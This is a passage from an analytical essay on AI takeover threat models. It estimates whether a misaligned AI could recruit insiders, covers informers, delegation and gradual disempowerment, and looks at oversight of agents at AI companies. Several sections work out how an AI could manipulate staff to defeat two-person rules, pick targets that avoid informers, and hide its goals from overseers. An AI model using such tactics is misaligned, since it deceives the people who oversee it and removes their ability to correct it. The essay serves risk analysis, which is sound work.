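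The third step is a problem for anyone who thinks succession is inevitable. If AI will take over anyway, an engineer has little reason to risk prison to bring it about. But the same belief could also weaken her resistance. She might let an AI copy itself because she thinks stopping it would only delay the takeover, just as a technician who takes a bribe may tell himself that someone else would have taken it.

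An effective accelerationist could hold all three beliefs and see no need to break the law. If progress comes from markets and experiments, they can help by founding a company, building better models or lobbying against regulation. Such work might make a takeover more likely, but the people doing it would usually be cooperating with AI development in general rather than with one AI's plan.

### Radical opinions and radical acts

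Research on violent extremism supports the distinction between believing in a cause and acting for it. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe separate pyramids for opinion and action. The opinion pyramid rises from people with no interest in a cause to sympathizers, people who justify violence, and people who feel a personal duty to use it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing to legal activists, people who break the law, and terrorists.

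Some researchers separate radical opinion from radical action because the great majority of people with radical opinions never act on them, while some people join violent groups without holding radical opinions first. Recruits may follow a friend, or want revenge, status or excitement. A list of known successionists would therefore be a poor guide to who might help an AI. Most of the people on it would be harmless, and it would miss people with other motives, such as a guard who helps only for money.

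A few people do act on such views. In May 2025, a man who thought it was wrong to bring people into existence bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He shared Benatar's goal but used violence, which Benatar rejects. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that someone can share a movement's conclusion without following its peaceful principles.

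The comparison with terrorism may understate how many people would help an AI. A terrorist usually has to be willing to kill and to risk death or a long prison sentence, while an engineer might only have to copy a file or ignore a warning, and might never see anyone harmed. Friends usually recruit people into violent groups, and an AI that talked to a lonely sympathizer every day could fill that role.

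On the other hand, extremist groups can recruit from large populations over many years, whereas an AI that needs access to one data center has to find a sympathizer among the few people who work there.

### How common these views are

There is no good estimate of how many people want AI to replace or rule humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum, but doesn't measure this. Samuel reports on researchers discussing a worthy successor at a symposium that a summary of the article calls niche. Attendees don't necessarily agree with the host, so even a full guest list would not give the number of supporters.

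Recent public polls are mostly about fear of AI. A Future of Life Institute (2025) survey found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its question did not cover whether people would accept an AI successor.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between May 29 and June 3. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who think extinction is likely but rank other issues higher may think it is far off, feel unable to prevent it, or worry more about paying the rent. The result therefore doesn't show that they would welcome extinction or, as the headline claims, that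 they don't care about it.

The only vote that comes close to measuring support is an informal one that de Garis held at the end of his talks. He asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe people out, and usually 40 to 60 percent said yes. These audiences can't represent the public, because they had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines and had just heard it. Some who voted yes may have been Cosmists, but others may simply have expected the machines to be friendly.

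## The argument that some people will always help

The argument is that an AI attempting a takeover will find the human helpers it needs, even if hardly anyone wants AI to replace or rule humanity. It may need only a few. People vary widely in what they are willing to do, and an AI on the internet can contact a very large number of them.

Probability theory supports part of this. If each person has the same small chance *p* of being willing to help, and one person's willingness tells us nothing about another's, the chance that a group of *N* people contains at least one willing person is

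1 − (1 − p)^N.

When *N* is the world's population, at least one person is practically certain to be willing, even if the chance for each person is only one in a billion. But the group that matters is usually much smaller, because most plans need someone who can open a particular door or run a particular machine.

### Who has made the argument

Bostrom states the argument in general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he was writing about technologies that could let individuals cause mass destruction, not about AIs looking for helpers. He imagines that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people never would, but he thinks that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". Some would do it for revenge or ideology, and others just to see what would happen.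 He calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom also explains that the residual poses little danger if, for example, only a handful of people can launch a nuclear first strike and only one in a million people in that position would choose to. The danger returns if motives such as money, status or fear of an enemy favor a launch, because ordinary people might then choose it too. An AI could also use ordinary motives, for example by bribing a guard or lying to a technician, and neither would need unusual values to help it.

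Writers on AI takeover usually make the argument in passing. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* says that AIs could recruit allies through "many different methods", but doesn't estimate how many people would agree. Soares and Yudkowsky's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". They compare the superintelligence to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, though a crime boss usually has loyal followers before he is arrested.

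In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes an AI that offers technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate with it. There are only about 200 countries, but each has its own land, electricity and police. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of accepting, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would accept.

Few people have tried to estimate what fraction of people would be willing to help. The essay on human traitors discussed earlier gives no figure. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) expects 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving humans, until AI has replaced those people too. He also thinks more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals.

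Critch bases the second estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. That is more evidence than anyone else offers, but his colleagues are not a random sample, and people can say such a thing in conversation without having to act on it. Tolerating a gradual change is also very different from secretly helping an AI to bring it about.

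### Willing, able, reachable and reliable

Someone willing to help an AI may still be useless to it. They must also be able to do the job, which may require a skill or a door pass. The AI has to find and contact them without alerting anyone else. Then they have to do the work properly and keep quiet about it.

If one person in 100,000 is willing to help an AI take over, that is 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people. Suppose one in 10,000 of those has the necessary access, which leaves eight. If the AI can find half of the eight, and half of those prove reliable, it has two helpers. These fractions are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only one in a million has the necessary access, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.08, even before accounting for those the AI can't find or rely on.

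AI systems are already good at reaching people. Soares and Yudkowsky mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But those people only came to stand in a street and watch a parade, which isn't evidence that they were able or willing to help an AI take over.

The access problem is clearest when a plan needs someone from a fixed group. The table assumes that 500 people have access to a critical system. The third column gives the chance that at least one of them is willing to help. The fourth column applies a two-person rule, under which nobody can perform a dangerous act alone. It divides the 500 people into 250 fixed pairs and gives the chance that both members of at least one pair are willing to help.

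| Share of people willing | Willing people in the world | At least one willing person among 500 | At least one willing pair among 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.5% | 0.0000025% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 4.9% | 0.00025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 39% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 99.3% | 2.5% |

Even with 80,000 willing people, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that one of them works in the right place. At Critch's lower figure for AI developers, however, the group working there would almost certainly include a sympathizer. But sympathizers might not act. If one in a hundred of them would commit a serious crime for an AI, the willing share would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the group includes a willing person would fall to 4.9 percent.

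The two-person rule makes a large difference in the table only because nobody chooses their partner. If one person in 1,000 is willing and any two of the 500 can arrange to work the same shift, the chance that the group contains at least two willing people is 9 percent, about 360 times the figure for fixed pairs.

### When one person's choice affects another's

The calculation also assumes that people choose independently, but the choices of friends, relatives and members of the same movement are correlated. If one person in 1,000 is willing, but the partner of a willing person has a 10 percent chance of being willing too, the chance of finding a willing pair rises from 0.025 to 2.5 percent. If partners always make the same choice, it is 22 percent.

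In one real example, John Walker, who worked with codes in the US Navy, spied for the Soviet Union and recruited his brother, his son and a friend into his spy ring. A background check that treated each of them as a separate risk would have missed that Walker was the main risk.

A shared ideology can have the same effect on a larger scale. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that ideologies will spread which relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. If such an ideology became popular in AI companies, the people whose access is most useful to an AI would be more willing than the public to help it take over.

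Clustering doesn't always help the AI. Suppose an average of one in 1,000 people would still help, but everyone in a workplace shares the same view. Then a given workplace of 500 has only a 0.1 percent chance of containing a helper, compared with 39 percent if people decide independently. Clustering therefore makes a plan less likely to succeed if it needs one helper at a particular site, but more likely if it needs many helpers together at any one site.

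Targeted persuasion breaks the assumption, and only in the AI's favor. An AI that works alongside the 500 every day could learn what each of them wants and use it to make them more willing to help. If it raised the willing share from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance of finding at least one helper would rise from 39 to over 99 percent. It could also try to persuade both members of a pair, which would undermine the two-person rule because the rule depends on each person judging separately.

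Safety plans can overlook this kind of influence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case for a company called RobotCorp with the National Protective Security Authority's guidance on human insiders. The RobotCorp case assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies mainly on monitoring and controls to catch it. It does not account for the AI influencing employees or helping malicious ones become more skilled. The paper concludes that AI and people may cause harm together, whether or not the people realize it.

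### Evidence from nuclear thieves and spies

An insider is a person with authorized access to a system, site or decision that a plan needs. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. That is good evidence that guards and fences are not enough, but it doesn't show what share of insiders take part in thefts. Insiders could be involved in every theft even if only 20 of a million nuclear workers ever took part in one.

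The motives behind past sabotage don't easily carry over to helping an AI take over, either. In one incident, an attacker set off explosives on top of a nuclear reactor's steel pressure vessel. Yet Bunn and Sagan think this and many similar acts were meant to send a message to management, not to spread radioactivity. A worker who wants to embarrass his employer might accept an AI's help, but he would have no reason to continue once he had made his point.

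Spying is a closer comparison, because a spy secretly helps an outside power over a long period. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, which Katherine Herbig wrote for the US Department of Defense, examines 209 people, or about three a year. If three million Americans held security clearances at any given time, that would be one case per million people per year. At that rate, a group of 500 would have a 0.5 percent chance of producing a spy in ten years.

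This calculation is very rough. The three million is an assumed round number, and the 209 include people who leaked information or broke export laws, some of whom may have had no clearance. The count also leaves out spies who were never caught. More importantly, foreign agents never approached most people with clearances, so the rate is weak evidence of how many would have agreed to a persuasive request.

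*Treason 101 By the Numbers* sorts 140 American spies by how they began:

| How they became spies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 87 | 62% |
| Recruited by family or friends | 24 | 17% |
| Recruited by foreign intelligence | 29 | 21% |

The large number of volunteers seems to favor the argument, since an AI might not have to look for helpers. But a volunteer has to know that somebody wants his help and where to offer it. The Soviet Union had embassies and a reputation for paying spies. An AI in hiding has neither, and if it advertised, the police could pose as volunteers. It would then depend on recruitment, which brought in far fewer spies. The 24 spies recruited by people close to them are further evidence against independence.

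### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are often cited as proof that most people will do terrible things if somebody tells them to. In the version he published in 1963, an experimenter told each of 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the man receiving them was an actor. Twenty-six participants, or 65 percent, continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

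That share is thousands of times higher than the rate for spies, but Milgram's participants were openly helping a respected university for about an hour. They had no crime to hide, and the experimenter was in the room to answer their doubts.

Milgram's other versions show how much these conditions matter. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to the end. When two people secretly working for Milgram refused to continue, 10 percent of participants went to the end. An AI that sends messages from a distance to people who can talk to their colleagues is closer to these versions than to the famous one. However, when participants did only a minor task while someone else gave the shocks, 37 out of 40 continued. An AI that divided its work among people could benefit from the same tendency.

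Later critics disagree about what the experiments measured. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder, and that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. In 2020, she and her colleagues reported that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. But Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, found that 70 percent of participants were prepared to go on past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent in a similar version of Milgram's experiment. Burger stopped everyone at that point for ethical reasons, so his study can't show how many would have gone to the end.

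The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that the participants were simply obeying. They think people continued because they believed in the scientific project, and they point out that the experimenter's most direct order, which told participants they had no choice, was the least effective. If they are right, an AI would get more help by convincing people that its work was worthwhile than by ordering them to help. None of this gives a percentage to use in the access calculation.

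### Informers and the cost of searching

People vary enough that, among 8 billion, some would help an AI take over and others would report its approach, even at great risk to themselves. By 1989, about 189,000 of East Germany's roughly 16 million people were secretly informing for the Stasi, its secret police. The Stasi pressured many of them, so the figure doesn't show how many people would report an AI unprompted. But the example does show that widespread informing tends to serve whoever controls the police, which would be the AI's opponents before a takeover but could be the AI afterwards.

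Informers make searching dangerous. Suppose that an AI approaches people one at a time, and that each has a chance *h* of helping and a chance *r* of reporting it. The rest ignore it. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

h ÷ (h + r).

If one person in 1,000 would help the AI and one in 20 would report the approach, the AI has only a 2 percent chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. Contacting a million people instead of a thousand doesn't by itself improve these odds, because the AI would reach more informers as well as more helpers. Any helpers it did recruit could also expose the plan later.

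An AI could improve its odds by choosing whom to approach. It might read what people write in public or notice what they tell it in conversation, without asking them for anything. If 20 percent of the people it chose would help and 5 percent would report it, it would have an 80 percent chance of finding one helper before anyone reported it, and a 64 percent chance of finding two. It could also start with a harmless favor, so that anyone who refused would have little to report.

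Reports don't always lead to action, either. If the authorities followed up only one in a hundred, the AI's chance of finding a helper safely would rise from 2 percent to 67 percent, even without careful selection. Such a low rate of follow-up might be realistic while people regard these reports as jokes or mistakes, but probably not after the first serious case.

### Why willing recruits have seldom been enough

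Human conspirators have always been able to find recruits, yet very few have taken over a country and none has taken over the world. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. The cult had thousands of followers, some with scientific training, and plenty of money. Although it did not lack willing helpers, its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people.

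The history of coups is less reassuring. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded. But the plotters were usually soldiers, officials or others who already belonged to the state, so they started with access that most conspirators lack. They also had to take control of only one country, and seizing its capital was often enough.

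A defender of the argument can reply that an AI could give a cult the scientific skill that Aum lacked, and could manage hundreds of recruits at once without getting tired. That may be right, but the AI would then be winning because of its own abilities, and the existence of willing people would explain much less of its success.

An AI could almost certainly get some human help. People already do small jobs for AI agents, and thousands of people came to a model's defense in the GPT-4o campaign. But an AI could get enough of the right help for only some plans, most plausibly those in which many people could do the same job. If any of 100,000 laboratory technicians could do the job, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being willing, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is willing. With 500 technicians, the chance is 0.5 percent. Anyone who claims that an AI would find the help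 it needs therefore has to say what the job is, how many people could do it, and how many of them would have to agree.

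## Handing power to AI willingly

If people willingly put an AI in charge, it doesn't have to find a corrupt technician or a lonely sympathizer. Willing delegation happens in the open and breaks no law, so informers pose little threat to an AI that gains power this way. Most people who delegate would never knowingly help a takeover, and each makes only a small decision.

### Why checking every decision loses

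*Takeover Not Required* gives the simplest version of the argument. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose writers speak only for themselves. In its example, two investment firms use equally powerful AIs to recommend trades. One firm's team asks its AI to explain each recommendation, studies its code and runs simulations before acting. The other firm follows its AI's recommendations without checking them. Once such AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

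A hypothetical example shows why the owners might accept the danger. Suppose each trade earns $100 on average, and the careful firm can check 50 trades a day while the other makes 1,000. The careful firm earns $5,000 a day and the careless one $100,000. Suppose also that blind trust carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a market crash that costs society $500 million. The expected damage is $500,000 a day, more than five times the extra $95,000 in profit. But a firm worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $20,000 a day. Its owners can therefore expect to gain $75,000 a day by trusting the AI, while everyone else bears most of the expected damage.

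The essay also explains why people might not take the power back. In 2016, Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40 percent. Once a gain like that becomes normal, giving it up looks like a loss. In the essay's example, a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Anyone who later proposes removing the AI seems to be proposing 100 deaths a week, although the hospital would only be returning to its old standard. Because people give the most work to the best AI they can get, the first system able to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy.

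The investment example works because speed matters more than caution in day trading. A company that builds bridges loses much less by waiting a week for an engineer's opinion. The hospital example is more general, but the hospital could still stop relying on the AI if it had kept enough doctors who could work without it.

### Reasons for letting an AI act freely

The researcher Kaj Sotala considers people who could keep an AI confined but choose to release it. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, gives four reasons:

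- They want the profit, or fear that competitors who give their AIs more freedom will beat them.
- They think confinement is wrong, or have come to see the AI as something like their child.
- They are confident that it is safe, because they think it is too weak to do harm or that it shares human values.
- They are desperate. Someone who is dying or losing a war may prefer a small chance that the AI will save them to almost certain death.

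His later summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds criminal or terrorist reasons. The profit motive is likely to influence the most people. It also makes overconfidence more likely, since people who earn money from an AI have a reason to believe it is safe.

Confinement may not help much if people do whatever the AI recommends. In Sotala's example, an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. An executive who wrongly overrules the AI will take the blame alone, while one who follows bad advice can say that everybody trusted it. Sotala cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's similar point that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a strategy AI nudges Google into increasingly questionable actions that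 make it more powerful, while code written by the AI secretly sabotages other people's AI projects.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) use "voluntary deployment" more narrowly. They are concerned with AI that would transform the world unstoppably and in a way that people could not survive. They categorize developers who fail to recognize this danger separately, which leaves three kinds who might release such an AI voluntarily. Indifferent developers pursue some other aim and accept human extinction as a side effect. Malicious developers, such as a terrorist group, hope to control the AI and use it to threaten their enemies. Confused developers are persuaded by a bad moral argument, which might come from an AI.

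A company that released the same AI because it mistakenly thought it was safe would be a case of "unrecognized misalignment". Better safety tests might stop that company, but an indifferent developer would ignore the results. Most of the delegation Sotala describes is therefore closer to a mistake than to voluntary deployment in Critch and Krueger's sense.

### Losing control without a seizure

People could also lose control without anyone releasing a dangerous AI. Critch and Krueger call one such route "economic displacement". Idealistic founders might set up companies run entirely by AI to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Other automated companies could mine and drill for their raw materials. If these companies could together maintain and expand an economy without people, humans would have nothing to offer them in trade and no way to influence them. No single team would have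 built this economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how, as AI improves, society gets much better at pursuing measurable goals and falls behind on others. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it soon finds out whether it has succeeded, but it can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Similarly, investors grow richer, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect on the world. People fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures, but the fixes eventually become so complicated that people have to leave them to AI too.

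*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because economies and states need human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did most of the work, people would have less money to influence what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

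Expecting this change could also make it harder to reverse. Firms and workers have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to have soon, so those skills disappear. A hospital that saved 100 lives a week before adopting AI might save only 60 if it removed the AI ten years later. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment, neither of which requires an AI to seek power. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

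Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, since their governments can also raise money without taxing most people's work. Some of them repress their citizens, but Norway has remained a democracy. That suggests strong institutions can survive such a change, although Norway still needs its people to work and still taxes them.

Rivalry could make people keep handing power to AI even when they see the danger. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares AI to the European powers in North America. A Native leader who was losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and his opponents would then have to make a deal with the French. Countries might likewise give AIs more and more military work to keep up with each other. Christiano expects some states to slow down, but thinks they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

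*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these accounts all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled for ten years, people might have time to change the law or rebuild lost skills. A gradual loss of control gives them more chances to react than a sudden attack would, though they would still have to agree that something had gone wrong.

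### Whether this is a takeover

Definitions of AI takeover differ in how they treat power that people hand over in return for something. Clarke and Martin's definition depends only on who makes the most consequential decisions and whether people would endorse those decision-makers' goals. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts a case as takeover only if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. It excludes cases in which the AIs acquired that power by paying or trading with people and largely kept their side of the deal.

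Suppose a parliament passes a law that puts an AI in charge of every ministry, including the army, on condition that it meets certain targets. The AI meets them all. Each year it also moves more of the budget into data centers so that it can run more copies of itself, which the voters would not support if they understood it. Assume that every other country has passed the same law, since one country isn't the whole world. The table applies both definitions to this case and three variations.

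| What happens | Clarke and Martin | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the deal and pursues its own goals | Takeover | No takeover |
| The AI keeps the deal and shares the voters' goals | No takeover | No takeover |
| Parliament dismisses the AI, which locks the ministers out | Takeover | Takeover |
| Parliament dismisses the AI, which leaves | No takeover once it has gone | No takeover |

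The definitions disagree only in the first row, which is the case that gradual scenarios mostly describe. Clarke and Martin's definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to people, because the data centers get built whether or not the AI broke a promise. Redwood's is closer to the ordinary meaning of "takeover", which suggests that someone took power.

It may also be hard to tell who is deciding. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, compares the situation to a child king who trusts his vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but someone predicting whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. The draft calls this "decision handoff" and distinguishes it from "trust handoff", in which an AI could take over if it tried and people rely on it not to. In *AI 2027*, trust handoff comes first, and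 in one ending the AIs keep obeying orders from chief executives and politicians for months afterward.

One commenter objected that almost any company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but nobody would say the shareholders had handed over trust. The employees' differing interests and the laws against sabotage protect the shareholders. Anyone using the term would therefore have to say how easily the AIs could coordinate and what would stop them.

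Consent is a harder problem if the AI hid its goals. If officials asked the AI what it wanted and it lied, the voters were deceived helpers, and their vote is no more valid as consent than a signature obtained by fraud. If nobody asked, the AI only stayed silent. That might be acceptable for someone selling a car, but the law usually expects a person who manages other people's money to disclose conflicts of interest, and an AI that runs ministries is more like the money manager. Redwood's definition doesn't settle this, because an AI could keep every written promise after lying about why it made them.

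People might also hand over power without the AI lying to them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI's misalignment might appear only under unusual conditions, or that people might know about it and use the AI anyway, as medieval lords used serfs without expecting their love. Consent would then be genuine, but it would cover only the people who gave it. A parliamentary majority can't consent for those who voted against handing over power, or for people not yet born.

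People must also be able to withdraw their consent if it is to protect them for long. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that delegation can stay accountable when people have the information, competence, resources and authority to challenge decisions and to change or end the arrangement. A government that dismissed its tax officials after automating the tax office would still have the authority to end the arrangement but not the competence.

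### How far delegation has gone

The most detailed figures come from the companies that develop AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected them in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems.

| What AI does or people check | Latest figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 90% (November 2026) | Anthropic |
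| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Agent work at OpenAI's research organization | 5.7 workdays per human workday (November 2026) | OpenAI |
| Anthropic agent transcripts that people review | About 50 of 50 to 100 million a week | Apollo Research, from Anthropic's figures |
| OpenAI coding-agent sessions passed on for review | 0.001% to 0.01% | Apollo Research, from OpenAI's figures |

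Of these figures, the share of code is the weakest measure of power, because a programmer can write every line of a program that someone else designed. "Leads" means Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic says Claude doesn't work fully autonomously on any part of the research it measured. Pistillo and colleagues find that people at these companies still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions about training and releasing models.

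The figures for human review are more worrying, though automated monitors check far more transcripts than people do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about one in 2,000 of them. Outsiders can't easily check any of this. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the most extensive independent assessment so far had most of its decisive evidence redacted.

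The pressure on the two investment firms also exists inside a single company. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, doubling Claude's speed would save only 10 minutes, while removing the waits would save 80. People can do other work while a session waits, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, each improvement in the AI makes human approval a larger share of the remaining delay.

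In war, formal human approval can provide very little oversight of AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats reports by Human Rights Watch and others that officers using AI-assisted targeting systems approved some outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had chosen the target. Approval may be a weak check even without time pressure. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86 percent of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor.

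Other large companies have published more about the risks of delegation than about how much they delegate. *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes a report in which Salesforce warns that AI could send emails a sales manager had not approved. It also quotes Palantir, which says AI is most effective and defensible when it supports human decisions instead of replacing them. So the companies know about the problem, but an employee under pressure to finish may still accept whatever the AI suggests.

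The closest public example to an automated ministry is largely symbolic. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating it, so a human remained legally accountable.

### What slows delegation, and when people reverse it

The strongest objection to these scenarios is that delegation can be expensive when it goes wrong. Sotala gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Automated trading continued after that loss. Sotala thinks such risks will make established companies cautious but encourage startups to give AI more control, since they need a way to beat larger rivals.

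Liability could make blind trust unprofitable for the careless investment firm. If the law required the firm to insure against the full $500 million loss, a fair premium would be about $500,000 a day. This works for accidents that an insurer can estimate and pay for, but not for a takeover, after which there might be no court to hear the claim.

Badly designed liability could also leave a human with the blame but no control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against this "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. It suggests adding deliberate friction to the approval process so that reviewers have to think about flagged decisions.

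People sometimes take back work they have given to automated systems. After schools in England canceled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used a statistical model to set students' A-level grades. The model lowered about 40 percent of the grades that teachers had recommended. The government abandoned it four days after the results came out and used the teachers' grades instead. Australia took about four years to end Robodebt, an automated system that wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money.

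Both systems were much simpler than modern AI, but it is still useful to compare how quickly they were withdrawn. In England, a whole year group received its grades on the same morning, and the teachers' grades were ready to replace them. In Australia, people received their debt notices separately and often had to dispute them alone.

Companies have also taken back work they had given to AI. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it started recruiting people for that work again, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. The reversal was only partial, because Klarna kept the assistant.

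AI developers can also stop individual systems. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began, a long time for an agent working at machine speed.

In all of these cases, somebody noticed that the system was doing badly. A misaligned AI that did excellent work would give its users much less reason to remove it, and if it wanted power, it would have a reason to work that well. Bad experience therefore protects people better against incompetent AI than against a capable AI that waits until nobody else can do its job, even if governments could by then agree on a shutdown.

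The AI Futures Project expects powerful people to trust AI too early, yet wait too long to let it make decisions. They might insist on approving each decision long after the AI had become able to take over, and their approval would make the arrangement look safer than it was. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing such approvals by putting deliberately flawed proposals among the AI's real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. US airport security does something similar when it projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

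## Organized human resistance

One reviewer can reject an AI's bad proposal alone. Stopping an AI that thousands of people use takes organized resistance, which is coordinated human action to stop, shut down or defeat an AI system. People have to get through five steps:

1. Notice that something dangerous is happening.
2. Agree that a particular AI is causing it.
3. Decide who has the authority to act.
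4. Act before the AI is out of reach.
5. Hold out against the costs, such as blackouts, lost income or retaliation.

The delays in the first four steps add up. Suppose people take 20 days to notice that an AI is stealing computing power, 10 to agree on the cause, 5 to decide who should act and 1 to shut the AI down. An AI that needs 30 days to copy itself somewhere safe would escape, even though people got every step right. Noticing the theft a week earlier would prevent the escape, but cutting the shutdown time from a day to an hour would not.

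Takeover stories differ in which step fails, and human helpers can make each failure more likely.

| Story | Where resistance fails | How helpers could cause the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden defeat | Noticing, or acting in time | An insider deletes a log or dismisses an alert |
| Slow dependence | Agreeing on the cause, then accepting the cost of switching AI off | People who profit from the AI argue that nothing is wrong |
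| Open war | Holding out | A government makes a separate peace with the AI |

Human unity hardly matters in a sudden defeat like the one in "brain in a box", because nobody has time to organize. If people come to depend on AI slowly, they have years to organize, but no single event forces a decision, and each year of delegation makes the AI harder to switch off. In an open war, the reason to fight is obvious and governments already have armies. Unity matters most in this case, because the fighting may last long enough for people to change sides.

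### Rulers and the obedience they need

People without an army can resist by refusing to work or obey. In the 16th century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the eyes and hands that his subjects lend him, so they can bring him down without fighting if they stop supporting him. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), by the American political scientist Gene Sharp, similarly argues that a ruler's power comes from sources such as skilled workers, money, police and a belief in his right to rule, all of which depend on people who could withdraw their cooperation. The book lists 198 methods of nonviolent action.

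The social scientist Brian Martin argued in 1989 that dividing society into rulers and subjects is too simple. In a bureaucracy or a market, most people have some power and also obey others, so there may be no single ruler to disobey. This is a particular problem in scenarios where people slowly become dependent on AI and control is spread across thousands of companies and offices.

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 nonviolent and violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, nonviolent ones were six times more likely to succeed. Chenoweth had expected violence to be more effective, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*.

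They give two main reasons. The first is that more people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign. The second is that a government that attacks unarmed people may lose its own supporters, and soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides if the protesters aren't trying to kill them.

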